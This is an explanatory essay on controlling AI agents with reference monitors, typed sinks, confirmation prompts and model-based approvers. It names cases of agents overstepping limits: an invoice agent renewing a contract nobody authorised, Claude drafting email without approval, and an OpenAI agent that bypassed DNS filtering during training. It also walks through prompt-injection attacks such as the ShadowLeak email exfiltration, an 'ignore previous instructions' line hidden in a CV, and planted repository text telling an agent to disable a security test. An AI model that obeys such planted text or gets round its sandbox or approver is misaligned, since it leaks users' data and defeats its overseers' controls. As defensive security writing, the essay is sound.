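# Reference Monitors and Typed Sinks: Controlling What AI Agents Run and Send

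## How an AI agent acts, how it is hijacked, and what a gate can do

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account and act on the results. An agent acts with its user's authority, so one that manages an inbox can send mail in the user's name, and one that repairs code can run commands on the user's machine. But strangers without that authority write much of what agents read, including web pages, incoming mail and a lot of the code. They can word this text so that the agent does something its user never asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody yet knows how to make a model resist it every time.

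Reference monitors and typed sinks are defences for an agent that may already have been hijacked by such a text. A reference monitor is a mechanism, separate from the model, that checks every action before it takes effect. A typed sink is an outlet, such as an email tool, with a declaration of what kind of data may leave through it and for whom. The reference monitor comes from American military computing of the early 1970s. The usual practice with agents is simpler, with the software stopping before a risky step and asking the user to confirm it.

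### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt, the full text the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model then either writes a reply to the user or emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function.

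Suppose the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model cannot open the file itself, but it can emit a call that names the shell tool and gives the command that prints the README as the argument. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may answer with another call. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a call. Bolin notes that the model may have made hundreds of calls by then.

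The model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out. Each action exists as a request in a fixed format before anything happens, so a defender can intervene at that point. However, the harness does not necessarily check the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not provide isolation by itself; isolation depends on the environment in which the tools run. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files a command can touch and whether it can reach the network) covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

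Each new prompt also contains the whole previous one, so a sentence from the third tool result is still there at the thirtieth call unless the harness has compressed the conversation to save space. If a stranger wrote the README, the stranger's words stay in the prompt alongside the user's.

### Prompt injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection", as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), and named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

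Language models have no such separation. A model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and predicts the next token from everything before it. The Record describes a system that screens job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the system may obey that line instead of reading it as part of the document.

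Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Each item in the initial Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that tells the model how much weight to give it. Other approaches train models to prefer real instructions over text that merely looks like one, or highlight which part is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such methods as overlaying a distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". They make the confusion rarer but not impossible, as a parameterised query does, and that matters when an attacker can reword the text and try again. Willison is accordingly scornful of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

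Early injections were blunt commands, but later ones look more like social engineering. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an example, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported to the company. The attack is an email that includes a pleasantry about the reader's week, refers to restructuring materials from last Thursday's meeting, and lists action items such as finalising role descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. One item asks the reader to find an employee's full name and address in another message in the inbox. Further down, the email says that the reader's assistant tool has full authorization to retrieve and process employee profiles, and that it should submit the name and address to a "compliance validation system" at a public location.

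The security company Radware disclosed the attack in September 2025 under the name ShadowLeak. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when the user had connected it to Gmail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* describes commands hidden in the email as white text on white or in microscopic type. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, which, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, made the leak nearly impossible for the affected organisation to detect. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user prompt, which asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might supply information about the user's new employee process. This prompt suited the attack because it sent the agent looking for the kind of material the email pretended to be. The result shows that a plausible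 office email could take data out of a widely used product about half the time when the user's request happened to fit, but it is not an estimate of how often agents in general succumb or of how current models would do.

A filter in front of the agent would struggle to catch an email like the restructuring one because, OpenAI argues, it must in effect detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The company compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and some of the lies will work, so the employer has a separate system cap the refunds. The NCSC uses an older term, the confused deputy, for a program that has authority and that an outsider can trick into misusing it. Both comparisons shift the focus from recognising the trick to limiting what a successful trick can do.

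### Sources and sinks

OpenAI borrows the terms "source" and "sink" from conventional security engineering. A source is anywhere data enters the agent, such as an inbox, a web page or a file, and an attacker can use it to influence what the agent does. A sink is a channel through which actions or data leave the agent, such as an email, a web request or a shell command.

The attacker needs both a source and a sink. In the restructuring email example, the source is the inbox and the sink is whatever tool submits the name and address to the public location. If the agent read only what the user wrote, the attacker would have no way to give it orders, and if it lacked the sink, it could not send the address there even if the email fooled the model completely. But useful tasks need both too, since an agent that answers mail has to read strangers' messages and send replies.

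Sinks are also hard to count. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, even if the request only loads an image, because the address can contain the stolen data. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. The model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of, and for the rest OpenAI has built a check on outgoing data called Safe Url.

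Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the data and sending it off. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers, with somewhat wider terms. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs; it has access to sensitive systems or private data; it can change state or communicate externally. In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an email assistant to forward the inbox to the attacker. To follow the rule, the developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties at once, the agent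 must not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable means of validation has to supervise it.

The rule is easy to apply and breaks the chain that leads to stolen data. Willison, writing as simonw in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that one of the permitted pairs is unsafe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing a secret. OpenAI's guide for enterprises partly supports his objection with a case in which a repository contains text instructing a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The repository is private, so the agent also has access to private data, but the damage does not depend on a leak. Meta does not present the rule as sufficient protection, and notes that a compliant design can still fail if, for example, a user blindly clicks through a warning.

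The objection rests on a distinction that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* between unauthorized release of information and unauthorized modification of it. An intruder can modify information without seeing it. A gate for agents has to handle both, because a check that looks only for leaked secrets will miss the disabled test.

### The reference monitor

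In 1972 the United States Air Force had a related problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that studied the problem. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about a malicious authorised user whose programs might seize control of the machine. An agent that has just read a hostile email poses much the same problem, because it has legitimate access to the system but may be following an attacker's instructions.

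The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to other programs, to data or to a device, a mechanism compares the reference with a list of what the user in question may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as read or write. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

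- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the checked program can alter gives no security.
- The system must invoke it always, for every reference.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

He shows how demanding these requirements are with a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write any device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and nobody could analyse it completely. Several teams had already broken into the system, so it did not resist tampering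 either.

Codex has a smaller gap of the same kind, because its sandbox confines the shell tool but leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own limits. They may do so reliably, but a monitor that met Anderson's second requirement would not have to depend on it.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave that second requirement its name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. They also argued that a system should refuse access by default and list what is allowed. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which someone soon reports, but a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed for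 years. Finally, they wanted the mechanism to be simple, because ordinary use never exercises improper access paths and only line-by-line inspection will find them.

Testing cannot replace that inspection. The Air Force had employed "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems, and by 1972 every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson observes that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. The security of a prompt filter is likewise unknown, even if the filter has stopped every attack its makers thought of.

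The reference monitor is a trusted component, which in security engineering means that its failure breaks the guarantee, whether or not it deserves the trust. Anderson concludes that if designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. In an agent with a working monitor, the language model does not have to be a trusted component, because the guarantee holds even if an attacker fools the model. But if developers add a second model to the gate to judge whether an action looks safe, that model becomes a trusted component, and it is far too large to analyse in the way Anderson had in mind.

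The 1972 design does not carry over so easily to agents in one respect. It assumes that the system has positively identified every user, then checks whether that user may perform the operation. A hijacked agent passes this check because it has the user's own credentials, and the user is allowed to send email. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Agents lack this because the harness can detect that the model emitted a call, but not whose sentence in the prompt caused it. Permission can fall short even without an attacker. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to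 enter into a contract.

A monitor for agents thus needs more information than who is requesting which operation, and labels on the data can supply some of it. An integrity label records how much the system trusts the data's source, so a stranger's email ranks below a sentence the user typed. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. Both labels must stay with the data when the agent copies it or combines it with other data.

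A developer can consider three designs for a gate between the model and the outside world. A confirmation gate stops the agent before certain actions until a person, or a model standing in for one, approves. A reference monitor checks every action against fixed rules without needing anyone's attention. Typed sinks put rules at the outlets. Each outlet declares what data it accepts, from what origin and for which recipients, and refuses the rest. The monitor and the typed sinks work together because the monitor enforces the sinks' declarations, which would otherwise be only documentation. Without those declarations, the monitor could check that the user may send email but would have no rule about what a particular email may contain or who may receive it.

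## Confirmation prompts: how they work and where they fail

Most commercial agents rely on a confirmation gate. In its basic form, the harness shows the user each tool call and carries it out only after the user clicks to approve it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Several subscription plans have had a different default since August 2026, but users can still choose this manual mode. Codex asks less often than Claude Code's manual mode because it has a sandbox. In its default mode, described by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Codex can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands there without asking. It asks the user for approval when an action would cross the sandbox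 boundary, for example to reach the network.

Answering every prompt is tedious, so products let users approve many actions at once. Permission can last for the session, as it does when a user lets Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder. Users can also tell Claude Code not to ask again about a kind of command, or list commands that may run without a prompt. Finally, they can turn prompts off entirely with a mode called bypassPermissions in Claude Code and Full Access in Codex, which users often call YOLO mode.

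The choice varies considerably between products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

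Asking the user has advantages. The developer doesn't need to write a policy or label the data, and the person who answers knows what they wanted. Michael and Roesner give the example of a fixed rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks a customer who wants to book through a small specialist travel agency, and it allows sharing for someone who never wants to share the details. A prompt lets each of them decide. Users do apply this kind of knowledge. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 64% said they checked unexpected requests more carefully.

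### What people approve

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's confirmation prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and the high rates do not prove that users are careless. To measure attention, researchers would have to insert a dangerous command and count how many users refuse it.

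Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people, and part of the drop may be because fast clickers get through more prompts. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a real project may well do better than 13.6%.

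A browser game produced a much higher catch rate. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed one threat in three. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players about them, which gave them a reason for suspicion that developers at work seldom have. Some players scored well by blocking nearly everything: 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The author says this is not an academic study. The gap between its result and Anthropic's is consistent with people looking hard only when they expect to find something, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

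Neither test covers people who are not programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including inbox chores and a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. They approved one of them, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, very often, and without it the rate is about 32%. None of the seven was an attack, and a participant may have approved a lounge pass just because they wanted one. Yan's figures therefore measure how far people hold an agent to its task, and are little evidence of whether they would notice an attack.

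In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest, at 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files. It was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, external interfaces and connected tools, which are the sinks through which stolen data would leave.

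Among developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action with little or no scrutiny, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve prompts faster.

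### Why approvals go wrong

An approval can fail for four reasons, which need different remedies: the user has stopped reading, the dialog leaves out what matters, the click approves more than the user saw, or no dialog appeared.

Habituation is the loss of attention through repetition. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their own carelessness. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

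Fewer and weightier prompts seem the natural cure, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though a plan also offers more to disagree with. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who answered every prompt. The result shows that people who ask to be consulted may still approve most requests. It does not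 rule out that fewer, weightier prompts could help, because Yan assigned some participants to this group later and not at random, and 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone out.

Even an attentive user can judge a command only by what the dialog shows. The most-missed command in the scalex.dev game ran a project script with the harmless-sounding name "analyze", and players approved it 64.7% of the time although the log above the prompt showed what the script contained. Players missed 52.5% of the threats hidden behind such names, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. A lack of context also leads people to refuse harmless commands. Players blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, traces 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not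 its effect.

Of the details a confirmation dialog omits, the origin of the data and the real recipient matter especially for prompt injection. A dialog may show that the agent wants to submit a name and address to a compliance system, but not that the instruction and the destination both came from a stranger's email, because the harness has no record of this to display. Similarly, the command that uploads code to a repository looks the same whether the repository is private or public. Anthropic has since made its automated check look up which it is, but a person reading only the command would have to know already.

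The third fault is that a click can authorise more than the action on the screen. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. It puts the figure at 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because an interpreter will run any program it receives. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI who had approved every command beginning with "python". The user who wrote such a rule had probably seen one harmless script. Approvals can also persist over time. Michael and Roesner could not revoke a folder permission in Claude Cowork after granting it, and an old session still had the permission when they reopened it.

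In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, recommends that the user approve each instance of an action that would breach the isolation, such as a new network connection: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." The reasoning resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to reusing an old check, since the second connection may carry different data to the same place. On its own, this rule would add prompts and make habituation worse, a risk that NVIDIA raises. It therefore combines the rule with narrow lists of permitted destinations, so that the user has to decide only on exceptions. NVIDIA also recommends blocking some actions even if the user approves them, such as an agent changing its own configuration files. Another way to narrow an approval is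 to tie it to one exact call, which a later section covers.

Many actions never produce a prompt, sometimes because the user has chosen to skip it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files involved users who had let the agent proceed without asking. In other cases, the user doesn't know that the agent can act without approval. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail there without approval, though ordinary chat required approval for the same access. They also watched the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The underlying request was marked as not requiring approval, and Claude, when asked, claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt.

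Confirmation prompts also leave gaps below the level of the tool call. NVIDIA notes that once the user has approved a program, the harness cannot see or control any further programs that the approved one starts. The approved command may also run a file that the agent edited earlier without needing permission.

### A second model as approver

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by having another model decide what to approve. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its apps on those plans.

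In auto mode, most actions still pass without review. Built-in rules allow the agent to search, read files, and make edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards through version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the approving model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons at length and makes the final decision.

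The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's own prose because it might persuade the classifier to approve the action, and tool results because they can carry hostile text. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the missing text, since sending passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. A separate probe scans the tool results and warns the agent if something looks like an injection. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the job's identifier came from a query or the agent made it up. A human approver has the same trouble telling where data came from.

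Codex's reviewer is a separate Codex agent that reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the approver changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so no one reviewed those. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have prompted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

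Both companies have published error rates, which come from different tests and do not allow a direct comparison:

| Approver | Test material | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | allowed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | allowed 5.7% |
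| Claude Code | the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | allowed 11% |
| Codex | real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | refused 0.9% |
| Codex | synthetic cases of an overeager agent | allowed 9.7% |
| Codex | synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | allowed 0.7% |

The 17% is based on nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, about twenty times as many as the two stages together. Some of the requests that users had approved may have deserved refusal, so the 0.9% for Codex may overstate its false alarm rate. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. The miss rate rises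 to 9.8% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Requests to tidy up show why consent is hard to judge. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In another case, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, the user asked to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. A user who did mean the remote branches would see the block as a false alarm. Failing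 to block an action can do serious damage, however. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode had stopped an agent in a long session from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Deletions the agent had already queued would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

The developers argue that a model approver interrupts people less than asking does and carries less risk than no check. The comparison with no check is easier to accept, given how many sessions already run in bypass mode. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that auto mode is also safer than the way people typically answer prompts. In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The classifier let 116 commands through in all, so using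 these testers as a second check would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

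None of this shows that the classifier is better than a careful person. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who scrutinises every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems. In auto mode, Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, but how much that manual review adds is uncertain. In another arm of Yan's study, a model referred all seven of the agent's out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

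Anthropic reports that no prompt injection attack succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, across 720 attempts. Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. The classifier's contribution is hard to see in this result, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. OpenAI's reviewer made a clearer difference in the same evaluation. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model in the test, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test does not show what an attacker could do by targeting the approvers directly. OpenAI's red-teaming found cases in which Codex's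 reviewer could be misled into approving a command, and later experiments examine such failures more closely. Trębacz and colleagues write that they do not expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

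## Placing the monitor so that every command and output passes through it

An approver, whether a person, a second model or a set of fixed rules, can stop only the actions that reach it. Complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to check every access, therefore depends largely on where the check is placed. Before placing it, a developer needs to list every path by which the agent can change something or send data out. The list should also include the paths that bring data in, since a tool result that enters the prompt unexamined can influence every later call.

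### An inventory of paths

The table lists the main paths for an agent with a shell, web access and email. A sub-agent is a separate run of the model that the main agent starts for part of a task. When it finishes, its report goes into the main agent's prompt.

| Path | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|
| Shell commands | in the harness before launch, where the text of the command is available; in the operating system while the command runs, which also covers the programs it starts |
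| File reads and writes | in the file tool for direct edits, and in the operating system for everything that commands do |
| Network requests | in the web-fetching tool, which has the full address; in a proxy that every process must go through |
| Messages, posts and comments | in the sending tool, or in a gateway in front of it, where recipient and text are separate fields |
| Links and images in replies | in the program that displays the reply, before it loads an image or makes a link clickable |
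| Memory notes | in the harness, when the agent saves a note and again when a later session loads it |
| Logs | in the harness as it writes each entry, and wherever logs leave the machine |
| Sub-agent reports | in the harness, before it hands the report to the main agent |
| Tool results | in the harness, between the tool's answer and the next prompt |

Images are easy to overlook because the agent makes no tool call to fetch them. The model writes an image address into its reply, and the program that displays the reply fetches the image. If that program is the user's browser, the request may come from a different machine than the agent's, so a check on the agent's network traffic could miss it.

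Memory notes let text from one session influence another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, studied the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three, a note the agent saved came back as instructions in the next session, and a note in the user's general memory file came back in every project. A stranger whose text gets into such a note can influence a later session even if the agent reads nothing else untrusted in it.

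Tool results can mislead an agent even when they contain no instructions. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A false date in a file had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock. An agent without a shell has no other clock to check, so Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override.

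The harness labels each sub-agent's report to identify its author. In one experiment, the sub-agent wrote a forged label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the forged label. Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in a quoted string, so the forged label was still visibly part of the content. Codex CLI placed the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so nothing distinguished the forged label from a real one. The experiment did not measure whether the forged label misled the model.

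Some code runs without any tool call, so a developer who works only from the list of tools will miss it. NVIDIA points to hooks, which are programs the harness runs at fixed moments, and to the scripts that start tool servers. Both often run outside the sandbox. Version-control systems also have hooks, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the places where an attacker's code can persist between sessions.

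### Six places for a check

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. A developer can write there that the agent must stay in one folder, or that it may open certain files only for a certain purpose. Only the prompt can express the second kind of rule. But the model receives the rule together with any text an attacker has planted, so the instruction can't enforce anything, though it may prevent honest mistakes.

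A check inside a single tool works with exact arguments. An email tool has the recipient, subject and text as separate fields. A file tool can follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, to find where a path leads before writing. However, the check covers only calls to that tool, so an agent that also has a shell can run a command that writes the same file or contacts the same server.

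A hook in the harness can apply one rule to all tools. Anthropic documents a Claude Code hook that runs before a tool call and receives the tool's name and arguments, including for tools from outside servers and calls made by sub-agents. The hook can miss calls if it is misconfigured, because developers can limit it to certain tools and get the names wrong. A filter that consists only of a server's name matches none of that server's tools, and a filter that uses the server's ordinary name fails if the server came with a plugin. Developers can also filter for particular shell commands, but this filter is only "best-effort", and Anthropic advises using the permission system for any rule that must hold. A hook without filters avoids these problems because it runs on every call. However, it receives only the text of a shell command and cannot control what the command's child processes do once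 it has started.

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a harness to list a server's tools and call them. A developer can place a gateway between the agent and these servers so that all calls and results pass through one program. Like a check in the tool, the gateway receives the recipient and the content. It can also apply one policy to many servers and run on a machine the agent cannot alter.

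Hegelich and colleagues cite earlier research which found that MCP has no mechanism for isolation or privilege control, and that a harmless server can become malicious after installation. A gateway can partly address this by refusing a tool whose description has changed since the user approved it. But built-in tools and shell commands bypass the gateway because they do not go through MCP, and the gateway cannot control what a server does with a call it has accepted.

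The operating system handles every file that a program opens and every connection it makes, however the program started. A process sandbox applies its restrictions at this level, so it covers the child processes that a hook misses. However, it has no information about what an action means. For example, an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger are both encrypted data going to the same server.

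A sandbox's coverage also depends on what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox surrounds shell commands and the processes they start, but Anthropic states that file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. The tools for reading and editing files run inside the Claude Code process, where permission rules apply instead. The University of Vermont warns its users that a sandbox rule against reading a folder does not apply to the built-in Read tool. Users can also loosen the sandbox's read rules, but they cannot override a refusal that an administrator has set in the permission rules.

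The alternative is to run the entire agent in a container or virtual machine, which, according to Anthropic, also restricts the file tools, servers and hooks. The checks then run in the same environment as the agent they are supposed to control, so this arrangement makes most sense if the important checks run outside that environment.

A network proxy is a program that all traffic must pass through. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and covers every script and subprocess. However, Anthropic explains that it allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the program requests and does not decrypt the traffic. If the user has approved a site that hosts code, the proxy cannot distinguish the user's repository there from an attacker's.

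Domain names are also a weak basis for deciding which connections to allow. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of an approved domain changes its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, so that the name points to a machine inside the user's own network. Li and colleagues therefore want the check to happen when the agent connects, because the real address is known then. Even looking up a name can leak data if the agent puts a secret in the name, so NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted servers. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

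### Combining them

Suppose a coding agent follows planted instructions to email a customer list to a stranger. The proxy allows the connection because the user's ordinary mail goes to the same server. A check in the email tool can reject the recipient, but the agent can bypass that check by writing a script that contacts the mail server directly, using a password it found in a configuration file.

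To cover both cases, the developer needs a check on the recipient, which can sit in the tool, a hook or a gateway. The developer also needs an operating-system boundary around everything the agent starts, with a proxy as the only way out. The mail password should stay outside that boundary, with the program that checks the recipient. The script then has no password to log in with, even if the proxy allows the connection.

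Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a service that sits between the agent's sandbox and GitHub. The Git client in the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with this service. The service verifies the credential and examines the request, for example to ensure that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. If the checks pass, the service attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub. Because the agent never holds that token, a child process cannot bypass the check.

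Many set-ups lack this separation. Developers often keep access keys in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In all three harnesses that Li and colleagues tested, one process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. All three agents ran the same model. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets by a route that never shares them with the agent.

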